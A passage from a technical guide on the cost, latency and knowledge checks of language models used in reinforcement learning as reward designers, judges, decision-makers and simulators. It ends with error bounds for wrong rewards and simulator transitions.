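*N* is the number of calls before deployment. The *t* terms are the average numbers of tokens the model reads and writes per call, and the *p* terms are the prices per token. *C*train is the computation for training policies, including policies that a search discards. *C*env is the cost of steps in the real environment, and *C*deploy is the cost of calls after deployment. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines replaces the token prices with the cost of GPU time.

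*N* depends on when the system consults the model:

| When the model runs | Number of calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Once per task or instruction | One for each | Translating an instruction into a task language |
| For each candidate in a training round | Rounds × candidates | Eureka's reward functions |
| For each labelled pair | Pairs × prompts per pair | RL-VLM-F's image comparisons, with two prompts each |
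| During real steps | Steps ÷ *k*, if it runs every *k* steps | Choosing actions, giving hints |
| During simulated steps | One per step | DreamGym, Simia |

### A million steps, priced

Suppose an agent trains for a million steps, and four designs each use a language model in a different role. A reward designer makes 80 calls, as in one Eureka search with five rounds of 16 functions. Each call has 10,000 input tokens, mostly environment code and feedback, and 2,000 output tokens. A judge compares 100,000 pairs of observations, with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per pair. A decision-maker picks every action, with 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens per action. A simulator produces a million steps, with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per step.

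OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for that model. For a small model, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 in September. The calls then cost:

| Use of the model | Calls | One call, Astra | All calls, Astra | All calls, Luna |
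|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | 80 | 16 cents | $12.80 | $0.16 |
| Preference pairs | 100,000 | 1 cent | $1,000 | $12.50 |
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 0.6 cents | $6,000 | $75 |
| Simulated steps | 1,000,000 | 2 cents | $20,000 | $250 |

Reward code costs the most per call but by far the least in total. Luna's input and output prices are both one-eightieth of Astra's, so the roles rank in the same order of cost with either model. The choice of model can affect cost as much as the choice of role: 80 Astra calls for reward code cost about as much as 100,000 preference labels from Luna. A builder who has settled on a role should therefore test whether a small model is good enough.

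A language model that writes reward code or supplies preferences adds no cost at deployment, because the finished policy runs without it. A model that picks actions has to keep running, and at one decision per second it makes 86,400 calls a day, which cost $518 with Astra and $6.48 with Luna. The same applies to an information processor that has to encode every observation.

These prices go out of date quickly. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The million action calls would have cost about $800 before the cut and $160 after it. Two months later, they cost $75 with GPT-6 Luna.

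### What changes the order

The table leaves out training, which uses most of the resources when a model writes reward code. If the search trains a policy for a million steps on each of its 80 reward functions, it uses 80 million steps, while the judge and the decision-maker use one million. The ranking therefore depends on the resources each step requires.

Suppose first that a million steps cost one cent, which is realistic for a fast simulator on a GPU. Then suppose that the agent is a physical robot that takes 50 steps a second and costs $20 an hour in supervision and wear. A million steps take the robot 5.6 hours and cost $111. With Astra's prices, the totals are:

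| Design | Fast simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | $14 | $8,900 |
| Preference pairs | $1,000 | $1,111 |
| Actions | $6,000 | $6,111 |
| Simulated steps only | $20,000 | $20,000 |

On the robot, reward code is more expensive than preferences or actions. Preferences become cheaper than reward code once a million steps cost more than $12.50, or more than 16 cents if Luna makes all the calls. This is a good reason to search for reward code in a conventional simulator and transfer only the final policy to the robot. The last row assumes a simulator already exists. A simulator trained on recordings, as DreamGym's was, also needs real steps at the start.

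Output length can also change the order. The example allows 50 tokens per action, which leaves little room for reasoning. Above 400 output tokens per action, choosing actions costs more than simulating steps. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each action raises the cost of choosing actions from $6,000 to $46,000. Inputs can be longer too. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, five times the example's whole input. If an agent sends its full history with every call, the early steps are billed each time.

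The example also gives every design the same number of steps, although many of these methods are meant to reduce it. If a decision-maker could already do the task and needed only 2,000 steps, its calls would cost $12, slightly less than the reward code. Preference labels would cost less than reward code if fewer than 1,280 pairs were enough. A designer therefore needs a small trial to estimate how many steps or labels each method requires.

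### Reported bills

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) reports model costs and computing time for LIMEN, which searches for observation code and reward code together. One search of 30 candidates cost about $3–11 in calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 10–37 cents per candidate, so the example's 16 cents is a reasonable estimate. The search also took 1–3 GPU hours on gridworlds and 6–7 on simulated robots.

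Those few GPU hours cover many simulated steps. In one task, a four-legged robot has to stay in place while it is pushed. Each candidate trained for 25 million steps with each of three random seeds, and a full search could use up to 2.25 billion steps. A physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 17 months to take that many. The simulator took only hours because it ran 4,096 copies of the environment at once. Jaswal and colleagues name computation as the main practical bottleneck. A slower simulator would increase the computation needed for evaluation, even if the model calls were free.

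The cost of one search can also understate the cost of a working result, because some searches fail. On the hardest gridworld task, two of five searches found interfaces with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. For a task like this, a builder should budget for two or three searches, perhaps more.

Other reward-code methods use much smaller searches. Wang, Tang and colleagues needed one to four model calls per design run in their tests on DoorKey and similar tasks, and they trained on ordinary processors. Trial runs added as many as 1,500 episodes, or 50%, to the 3,000 in full training. Four calls of the example's size would cost 8 cents at Claude Haiku 4.5's prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the extra training matters more than the calls.

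BIRD's budget of 40 policies per search comes to 40 million steps if each training takes a million, as in its button-pressing example. Developing a new search method takes far more computation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports limiting most development runs to 24–30 trainings to save computation. With at least three seeds per experiment, the 24 configurations tried would still take about 7,000 trainings if each ran on all four development tasks. Someone who needs one reward function should probably start with a published configuration instead of tuning the search.

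The cost of a method that calls the model during real steps can be estimated from the number of calls. Jain and Grossmann's five-million-frame runs, with a hint every five steps, each required a million calls. If each hint used as many tokens as an action in the example, a run would cost $6,000 with Astra or $75 with Luna. A careful comparison might require ten seeds, which would multiply both figures by ten.

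For simulation, Liu and colleagues claim that a specialised simulator cut costs by more than 90%. They replaced several large models in EnvScaler's pipeline with their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, which had about 59 times fewer parameters. The number of environments that passed the pipeline's quality check rose from 191 to 204. The saving applies to building environments, so it doesn't show what training an agent would cost. They also acknowledge that the quality check overlaps with the kind of data used to train the small model, which makes the higher yield less convincing.

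A builder has to add the cost of fine-tuning to such a figure and compare the total with the simplest alternative, which is moving from Astra to Luna. That cuts the token bill by almost 99% without any training. A specialised simulator is therefore worthwhile only if it is more accurate or can run on the builder's own machines.

### Latency

A model can be cheap enough for a task and still be too slow. A controller that runs at 50 Hz makes 50 decisions a second, so it has 20 milliseconds for each. That time has to cover reading the sensors, sending the request, processing the prompt and generating the answer. A rough formula for the delay is

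$$T = T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{t_{\text{out}}}{v}$$

where *v* is the number of tokens the model generates per second. At 100 tokens per second, a 50-token answer takes 500 milliseconds to generate, or 25 control steps. To fit the answer alone into 20 milliseconds, the model would need to generate 2,500 tokens per second, with no time left for anything else.

The faster service that providers sell does not close a gap of this size. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. In the example, it would cut the generation time to 200 milliseconds, which is still ten control steps, and raise the bill for a million actions to $12,000. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its Ultrafast service on GPT-6.2 Astra, rising to six times in March 2027. A million actions would cost $18,000 before the increase and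 $36,000 after it.

Latency matters most for information processors and decision-makers, because the agent has to wait for their output before it can act. A judge can score an episode after it ends, and reward code needs no calls during training. A slow simulator slows training but doesn't affect a deployed agent. At half a second per call, a million consecutive calls take 5.8 days. Running 100 simulated episodes in parallel cuts this to about 1.4 hours, if the provider's rate limits allow it. A builder with one physical robot can't run episodes in parallel.

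Kumar avoids the problem by having the coding agent revise the controller only between episodes. This keeps the controller's timing predictable even though a language model's response time is long and variable. It also keeps the number of calls low. The agent needed two calls for moving a can, three for lifting a cube and 20 for stacking cubes.

But those counts depend on the model. When Kumar replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.3, Codex solved none of the three tasks within the same number of attempts. A builder who changes models to save money or time should measure the cost per working controller, because the cost per call doesn't account for failures.

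### Caching and batch processing

*Prompt caching* lets the provider reuse its processing of text that many prompts start with. It is most useful for agents with long, fixed instructions. Anthropic says its standard browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to a request. At Claude Fable 5.2's normal price, those tokens alone would cost $52,800 over a million actions. Reading them from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, which cuts the total to $1,320, plus about 7 cents each time the system has to store them again for five minutes.

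Prompt caching does not make the model less accurate, because the model still processes the full prompt. The designer has to keep the opening text identical across calls and put changing observations at the end. Calls also have to be frequent enough to reuse the stored text before it expires. On most Claude models, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price and pays off after one reuse. Storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price and pays off after two. Caching does not reduce the cost of output tokens, so it helps less with simulators that write long responses.

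A system can also store the model's answers and reuse them when the same input returns, which is called *response caching*. If 90% of the inputs are repeats, the million action calls fall to 100,000 and the cost with Astra falls from $6,000 to $600. A stored answer also arrives much faster than a new one. In DoorKey, an agent that keeps walking into a wall sees the same view each time, so the system would need only one answer for that view.

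However, identical views can require different actions when the right choice depends on something the agent saw earlier. The stored entry then has to include that history, and longer histories repeat less often. Caching also removes variation. If a model answers a difficult question correctly 70% of the time but the cache stores one of its wrong answers, the system will repeat that answer until somebody clears the entry. Reusing answers for inputs that are only similar saves more calls, but the system may then treat a locked door like an open one.

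Anthropic halves its token prices for batch requests, which it can process later. Batching would cut the cost of the 100,000 preference comparisons from $1,000 to $500, provided the agent can continue with its current reward network until the labels arrive. Researchers can also batch the requests for reward functions within one search round. A decision-maker can't use this discount during an episode, because it has to choose each action before it receives the next observation.

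### Calling the model every k steps

If the model runs once every *k* steps, both its cost and its call rate fall by a factor of *k*. With Astra, the million-step run costs $1,200 for *k* = 5 and $600 for *k* = 10. Something else has to control the agent between calls, such as a small policy network, a stored plan or a skill like "go to the key".

Calling the model less often makes the agent slower to respond to changes. On Jain and Grossmann's hardest task, halving the number of hints also removed most of their benefit. The right interval between calls depends on how long the advice stays useful. "Turn left" may be out of date after one step, while "fetch the key" remains useful until the agent has it.

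On a real-time controller, *k* also has a lower limit. If an answer takes two seconds at 50 Hz, the agent completes 100 steps before the answer arrives. If *k* is below 100, requests will queue up unless several run at once. Even with a larger *k*, each answer will describe a scene from two seconds earlier, so the designer should have the model choose goals that will still make sense after the delay.

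Calling the model at particular events can work better than calling it at a fixed interval. In DoorKey, the system could ask for a new sub-goal at the start of each episode, when the agent picks up the key and when the door opens. If episodes averaged 30 steps, this would require about 100,000 calls over a million steps, the same number as with *k* = 10, but the calls would come when the plan needs to change. But the system has to detect those events, and an agent that gets stuck may never trigger one. Forcing a new call after a certain number of steps guards against this.

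### Distilling the model into a small network

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce a larger model's outputs, so that the small network can run alone. For a decision-maker, the system queries the language model for actions in a sample of states and trains the network on those actions. Labelling 100,000 states with Astra costs $600 at the example's token counts. An agent that queries Astra once every second would spend the same amount in about 28 hours, so distillation is cheaper for any longer use, not counting the cost of training the network. A small enough network can also meet a 20-millisecond deadline on the robot's own computer.

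RL-VLM-F and Motif already apply this idea to a judge through their reward networks. For an information processor, the same approach could replace a large encoder with a smaller one trained to produce the same vectors.

The small network lacks much of the language model's general knowledge. A network distilled on DoorKey might handle new room layouts well, but its training would not have taught it how to open a locked box, whereas the original model might predict that a key opens it. The network also can't follow a new kind of instruction unless its training included similar ones.

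The network may fail even on the original task if the labelled states all come from good episodes, because its own mistakes will take it to states that the language model never labelled. As with Zhang and colleagues' decision tree, a builder can reduce this problem by also labelling the states that the network reaches. Each round of 10,000 new labels costs another $60 with Astra. If the task has a usable reward, further reinforcement learning can improve the network without more labels, as it did for LLM4Teach's students, but the extra environment steps must be added to the total.

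## Testing what the model already knows about the task

The general knowledge that a distilled network lacks is the main reason to use a language model in the first place. How much of that knowledge applies to a given task varies, and each role draws on a different part of it:

| Role | What the model has to know | In DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Information processor | Which features matter | Does the agent's input need to include whether it holds the key? |
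| Reward designer | What counts as progress | Is an agent with the key closer to success than one without it? |
| Decision-maker | Which action is good | What should the agent do at the locked door with the key in hand? |
| Generator, as world simulator | What happens next | What will the agent see after it toggles the door? |

A model can have one kind of knowledge about a task and lack another. When Claude Haiku wrote rewards for DoorKey, it correctly identified which events were progress but sometimes misread the action numbers. A decision-maker with the same misunderstanding would have sent the agent the wrong way.

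### Rewards against direct action in 2024

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared two of these kinds of knowledge on the same tasks. A language model either chose every action or supplied the reward for a separate agent. They used four domains:

- MiniWob-Hard, five small web tasks that earlier systems had found difficult, such as ticking checkboxes and counting shapes
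- Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word and receives coloured hints about each letter
- NetHack, the dungeon game used to test Motif
- three Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, plays football or sweeps an object into a hole

To choose actions directly, they used GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism. To generate most of the rewards, they used smaller open models, Llama 3 for text observations and PaliGemma for image observations. The agents trained on the generated reward alone, and each result is an average over ten random seeds.

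They tried four types of reward: direct scores from 0 to 5, preferences between pairs of observations, reward code, and the similarity between the vectors of an observation and a written goal. Only preferences produced useful rewards in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well as preferences on MiniWob's short tasks but much worse in NetHack, and vector similarity did worst overall.

MiniWob was the only environment where GPT-4o, acting directly, matched the agents trained on preferences, although it was more capable than the model that supplied those preferences. But the agents practised in the environment and GPT-4o did not, so the gap reflects learning as well as knowledge. Klissarov and colleagues also left out ready-made skills like SayCan's, so GPT-4o had to control the robot arm one small movement at a time.

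Reward code depended heavily on extra information, as their success rates on Meta-World show:

| Source of the reward | Input | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% |
| Code from GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code from Llama 3 70B | Robot's state variables | None | 0% |
| Code from Llama 3 70B | Robot's state variables | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
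| Code from GPT-4o | Robot's state variables | None | 5% |
| Code from GPT-4o | Robot's state variables | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Preferences from PaliGemma | Images | None | 72% |

GPT-4o presumably had the concept of an open drawer in every row, but it lacked information about how this environment represents one, and code can't work without that. PaliGemma only had to recognise progress in a picture. Its 72% may include fine-tuning, because preferences reached only 15% on the sweeping task before fine-tuning, and an average of 72% over the three tasks would then require near-perfect results on the other two.

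The preferences seem to have worked because the reward learned from them rewarded progress toward the goal. In a gridworld with a key, a door and a goal, much like DoorKey, the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and opened the door. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the sparse reward. In Wordle, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal policy.

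The prompt and the choice of examples still mattered. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues replaced Motif's penalty for repeated messages with an instruction to prefer sequences without repetition. The instruction worked about as well as the penalty, but only when the model compared whole sequences from the agent's current behaviour. When they collected all the preferences in advance, performance collapsed.

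### Probing what happens next

GPT-4o may have played weakly because it didn't understand how the environments worked. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues showed a language model the current observation and an action, and had it choose between the true next observation and a random one. Given two successive observations, it also had to choose between the true action and a random one. Guessing would score 50% on either test, and the model did relatively poorly on both. They suggest that this lack of understanding could explain the weak direct play in NetHack and Meta-World, but that something else must also contribute in Wordle.

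A stricter test required the model to write out the next observation. It was right 65% of the time on MiniWob, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. Some errors were unavoidable, because the next hint in Wordle depends on a word the player can't see, and NetHack has hidden areas and random events. Although the model never predicted the next NetHack screen correctly, its judgments of which of two screens showed more progress were good enough to train an agent.

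### What newer models may have changed

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have since improved at direct action more than at almost anything else in this comparison, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs for Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill that did well on Meta-World, where GPT-4o had done poorly. A current frontier model would probably play Wordle and use websites much better than GPT-4o did.

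The ranking from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to frontier models. It may still hold for small models, several of which did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 even in late 2026. PaliGemma gave useful preferences, which shows that a model can recognise progress long before it can act well.

### Choosing the shorter description

Before testing a language model, a builder can also reason about what it is likely to know. Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, argue that the language model should supply either the policy or the world model, whichever has the shorter description. If the world model's description is much shorter, the language model should describe how the world works and a search algorithm should choose the actions.

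The argument rests on the principle of minimum description length, which has support from learning theory. Suppose a learner finds a rule that takes *L* bits to write down, using *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A rule with a description 20 times as long needs about 20 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

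The difference can be large in flight planning, one of their examples. Suppose there are 100 airports, each with direct flights to five others. Naming one airport takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so a world model that lists the 500 direct flights takes about 3,300 bits. A policy written as a table must name the next stop for each of the 9,900 combinations of current airport and destination, which takes about 66,000 bits. The world model also needs a search algorithm, but that adds only a few thousand bits regardless of the number of airports. With 1,000 airports, the flight list takes about 50,000 bits and the policy table about 10 million.

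A language model is therefore more likely to know which cities have direct flights than to know the best next stop for every journey. Zhao and colleagues give a travel itinerary as a case where the policy is shorter than the world model. A sensible plan for three days in Rome fits in a few lines, while a model of the city's queues, opening hours and transport would be much longer.

However, the comparison depends on how the policy is written. A program that stores the flight list and searches it is also a policy, and it is about as short as the world model plus the search. The argument favours the world model only when the alternative is a language model that must produce each action without searching. Length is also an imperfect guide to what a model has learned, because a long set of directions may appear on thousands of web pages and a short rule for a company's own software may not appear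 on any.

With those limits, the argument fits some of the evidence. The rule for colouring letters in Wordle takes three sentences to state, but good play requires working out what each guess would reveal about the remaining words. That could be why GPT-4o understood the game's dynamics but did not play well. Gemini's planning programs for the random gridworlds also fit the argument.

The same reasoning may explain why preferences succeed, although Zhao and colleagues apply it only to policies and world models. In DoorKey, "key, then door, then green square" fully describes progress and is much shorter than the rules of movement or a policy for every room. NetHack's rules would fill many pages, but "going deeper and opening doors is usually good" is already useful.

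### Separating knowledge from recall

A model can do well on a public benchmark because it knows what keys are for, or because it remembers the benchmark. The first kind of knowledge will help in a new building, but the second won't. *Contamination* is the presence of a test or its solution in the training data, and it makes the two hard to tell apart. MiniGrid's code and documentation are public, so the concern applies to every DoorKey result involving a language model. Researchers can change the task to find out what the model relies on:

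| Change | Example in DoorKey | What a fall in performance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the objects and actions, keep the rules | "Key" becomes "item A" | The model relied on what the names mean |
| Alter a rule, keep the names | A ball opens the door and the key does nothing | The model assumed the usual rule |
| Make a new environment | A random board with unfamiliar kinds of cell | The model relied on familiarity with the original |

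### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known renaming test uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same states and moves but replaces the name of every action and relation with an uninformative symbol. A conventional planning program ignores the meaning of names, so the two versions are equally hard for it.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, with a larger share of the names replaced each time, and ran every plan through a program that checked whether it worked:

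| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The shortest solution to each task stayed the same, so only the names can explain the fall from 27 solved tasks to 16. With 40 tasks, the small rise at the end is probably noise. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more actions that broke the required format or were impossible at that point. It may have lost track of what the strange symbols stood for, or it may just have copied them incorrectly. Replacing the names with short, ordinary words that carry no hint would help to separate these two causes.

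Frontier models depend on names much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They then replaced every action, relation and object name with a random string. The models solved the following numbers of tasks without any tools:

| Solver | All 360 tasks, normal names | All 360 tasks, random names | Blocksworld (45), normal | Blocksworld (45), random |
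|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 lost all of its performance when the names were removed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6% and stayed close to a planner that had won an international competition. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept finding highly efficient plans when an equivalent of Blocksworld was disguised as a graph problem.

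Gemini 3.1 Pro compensated for the loss of familiar names with much longer reasoning, which sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. A model used as a decision-maker could therefore use far more tokens per action in an environment with unfamiliar names than in a familiar one.

Renaming doesn't fully rule out recall, because a model can recognise a puzzle from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, despite the random names. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. With renaming, its total fell from 104 solved tasks to 97 across the four domains it identified and from 141 to 134 across the four it never identified, a loss of seven in each group.

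### Wordle with the wrong colours

Changing a rule can expose a different weakness, where the model relies on knowledge that is no longer true. Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of Wordle's colours and called the result Eldrow. In Wordle, the model's preferences had matched the value of a position almost perfectly, but in Eldrow they correlated very poorly with it. An agent trained on those preferences would have received rewards for the wrong guesses.

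*Perplexity*, a common measure of familiarity, is higher when a text is more unexpected to a model. It was 5.06 for a description of Wordle's rules and 6.97 for Eldrow's, a fairly small difference given how much the quality of the reward changed. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation, so the model could reason with the new colours once it had been told about them.

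A builder should use both tests because they can give different results. Renaming is the relevant test for a warehouse where staff call every container by a code. Altering the rules matters more for a building where doors lock automatically, because the objects there have familiar names but some behave unusually. If the real task has ordinary names and ordinary rules, a lower score on either test may not matter.

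A new environment removes both aids at once, as the random gridworlds did. Success there is good evidence of general reasoning, but the score may underestimate how well the model would do on a task where its knowledge applies.

### Recall in generated code

Code raises the same problem because so much of it is public. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested whether models work out a program's output from the code or recall it from memory. After the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes returned the old output, which was now wrong. These errors became much rarer and often disappeared when the researchers also disguised the variable names, so the original names had apparently been triggering the memorised answer.

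Generated simulators can also contain remembered details. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) found that some of the generated code for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, used the same constants as versions available online, though the code that updated the state was different. The researchers also used a modified version of the game RTFM, and this version had no published solution to copy. A builder can check for remembered details by changing a published constant, such as DoorKey's time limit, and seeing whether the generated code still uses the old one.

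Researchers have tested reward code less directly. The closest experiment is probably in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system called Pinductor on MiniGrid and other partly observable tasks. A language model uses ten recorded episodes to write code for the starting state, transitions, observations and reward. Pinductor checks how well the code explains the recordings, sends the errors back for revision and gives the best version to a planner. It was competitive with deep learning agents trained on 330 times as many episodes.

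Giving the code's classes generic names had no detectable effect on the programs. But performance fell when the researchers withheld more of the information about what things meant, and they conclude that the method relies heavily on this information. The labels left after renaming the classes, such as object types and action names, may have been enough to identify the task. A renaming test therefore has to cover every label the model can see, including comments, file names and the task description.

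In a narrower test on DoorKey, Wang and colleagues removed the short text descriptions of events that their reward functions could normally use, and success fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward functions evidently relied little on the descriptions, but the objects kept their names, so the test reveals little about what would happen if "key" meant nothing to the model.

### Supplying what is missing

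If a probe shows that the model lacks facts about the task, the easiest remedy is to describe them in the prompt. This worked for Eldrow's colours, for the hidden rule in one of the random gridworlds and for GPT-4o's reward code on Meta-World. It only works when somebody knows the facts and can put them into words.

Fine-tuning can teach things that are hard to describe, such as what a scene looks like. PaliGemma's preferences had led to only 15% success on Meta-World's sweeping task. Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task, then trained PaliGemma to reproduce the captions. A few passes through about 100 captioned images were enough to significantly improve the agent's results. Of PaliGemma's scores on four general tests of image understanding, three fell only slightly and one rose.

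They also fine-tuned PaliGemma to choose actions by imitating an expert on the same task. Any significant gain in performance came with the loss of the model's earlier abilities. This may be partly because producing codes for robot movements instead of sentences was a large change for the model. The loss matters if the model must also follow new instructions or explain its behaviour. If it only has to sweep objects into a hole, Klissarov and colleagues note that training it directly on actions can be the better choice.

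The captions came from GPT-4o, so the experiment transferred knowledge from a stronger model to PaliGemma. A builder can often skip this transfer by using the stronger model as the judge, unless the number of comparisons makes that too expensive. A model used as a simulator can get the missing knowledge from recordings of the real environment, as Li and colleagues' small model did in ALFWorld.

Fine-tuning on a single set of names could leave the model dependent on them. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a training schedule that replaces the names in a growing share of the examples, from none at the start to all by the end. A builder who expects the names to change after deployment could try the same schedule.

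### Probes to run before choosing a role

A builder can test each kind of knowledge with about 50 states from recorded episodes, before training any agent:

1. **Features.** Have the model list what the agent needs to know. Then look for recorded states that match on everything in the list but require different actions.
2. **Progress.** Show the model pairs of states and have it choose the one closer to the goal. Include near misses.
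3. **Actions.** Have the model choose an action in states where an expert or a planner can supply the right answer.
4. **Next state.** Show the model a state and an action, and have it choose between the true result and one that differs in a single important detail, such as whether the door opened. A random alternative, like those in the 2024 study, can be too easy to rule out.

With 50 two-choice questions, a model that guesses will get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time. A score that high is evidence of some knowledge, though the model may still not know enough for the role. Before using the model as a generator, the builder should also have it write out complete next states, because choosing between two options is much easier than writing one.

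The builder should then repeat the last three probes with the names replaced, then with one rule altered, and then with that change explained in the prompt. Using the same states each time lets the builder count the answers that changed, as Debnath and colleagues did with their 40 tasks. If the explanation corrects the answers, the finished system needs the same explanation in its prompt. If it doesn't, the builder can fine-tune the model or consider a role that requires different knowledge.

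Three probes in four versions come to 600 questions. At the example price of 1 cent per comparison, they would cost about $6 with GPT-6.2 Astra, or more if the model reasons at length. The probes should use the model and the observation format planned for the finished system, because a model that understands a text map of DoorKey may still misread the tile codes.

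## How errors in each role affect the learned policy

Even a model that passes its probes will sometimes give a slightly wrong reward, prediction, action or description. For each kind of error, researchers have proved an upper bound on how much return the agent can lose. These bounds show how quickly the loss can grow as tasks get longer.

Below, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an agent's return is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This maximum is also used as the *effective horizon*, a rough count of how many future steps matter. For γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, but an agent may need about 460 steps to come within 1 of its full return, according to a formula that Kearns and Singh proved in 2002.

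### A reward that is slightly wrong

Suppose a generated reward differs from the true one by at most ε at every step. The return of any fixed policy is then off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). But the agent chooses its policy by the wrong reward, which can double the loss. Let *V* be the true return, *V̂* the return under the wrong reward, π* the truly best policy and π̂ the policy that looks best under the wrong reward. Then

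$$V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le \hat V(\hat\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le V(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest return under the wrong reward. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1−γ).

The loss can be that large. Suppose two activities have true rewards of 0.52 and 0.50 per step and ε is 0.01. The wrong reward function can give both 0.51, so the agent may choose the worse activity and lose 0.02 at every step. The total discounted loss is then 0.2 with γ = 0.9 and 2 with γ = 0.99.

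Most errors reduce the policy's return by less than the bound. The potential in the earlier DoorKey example subtracts 0.6 on the last step, so ε is 0.6 and the bound is 120, yet potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy. The bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key has a much smaller ε, but it made never opening the door yield more reward than finishing. Its bound is 2, which is more than the maximum reward for reaching the goal, so the bound didn't rule out this failure.

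### A simulator with wrong transitions

For a simulator, let δ be the largest amount of probability it misplaces among the next states, over all states and actions. If a stiff door opens on 90% of attempts in reality and 89% in the simulator, the error for that action is 0.01.

Kearns and Singh's *simulation lemma* stated how accurate a model has to be for every policy's return to come out nearly right. Later work put it in a simpler form. In one step, the simulator misplaces at most δ of the probability, and each misplaced unit can cost the agent its whole future return, which is worth at most γ/(1−γ) now. The same thing can happen again from the next state. If Δ is the largest error in any policy's return, then

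$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Choosing a policy inside the simulator doubles this bound, by the same argument as for rewards. Some papers measure the error as a sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice δ, so their constants look different.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the lemma allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, which is nearly useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting, because the lemma keeps adding errors for probability that the simulator has already misplaced. They instead track the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree, which is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after *t* steps. This gives

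$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

or 0.83 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 for γ = 0.99. No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions. Lobel and Parr's example is an agent that really stays in a state paying 1 forever, while the simulator moves it to a worthless state with a small probability at each step.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far ahead an agent can safely plan with a given simulator. Suppose a designer can accept the simulator and reality ranking two policies in opposite orders, unless both margins are greater than 1. The longest effective horizon that guarantees this is 11 steps when the simulator's error δ is 0.01, and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. Planning about nine times as far ahead therefore requires a simulator 100 times as accurate.

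### Actions copied from a teacher

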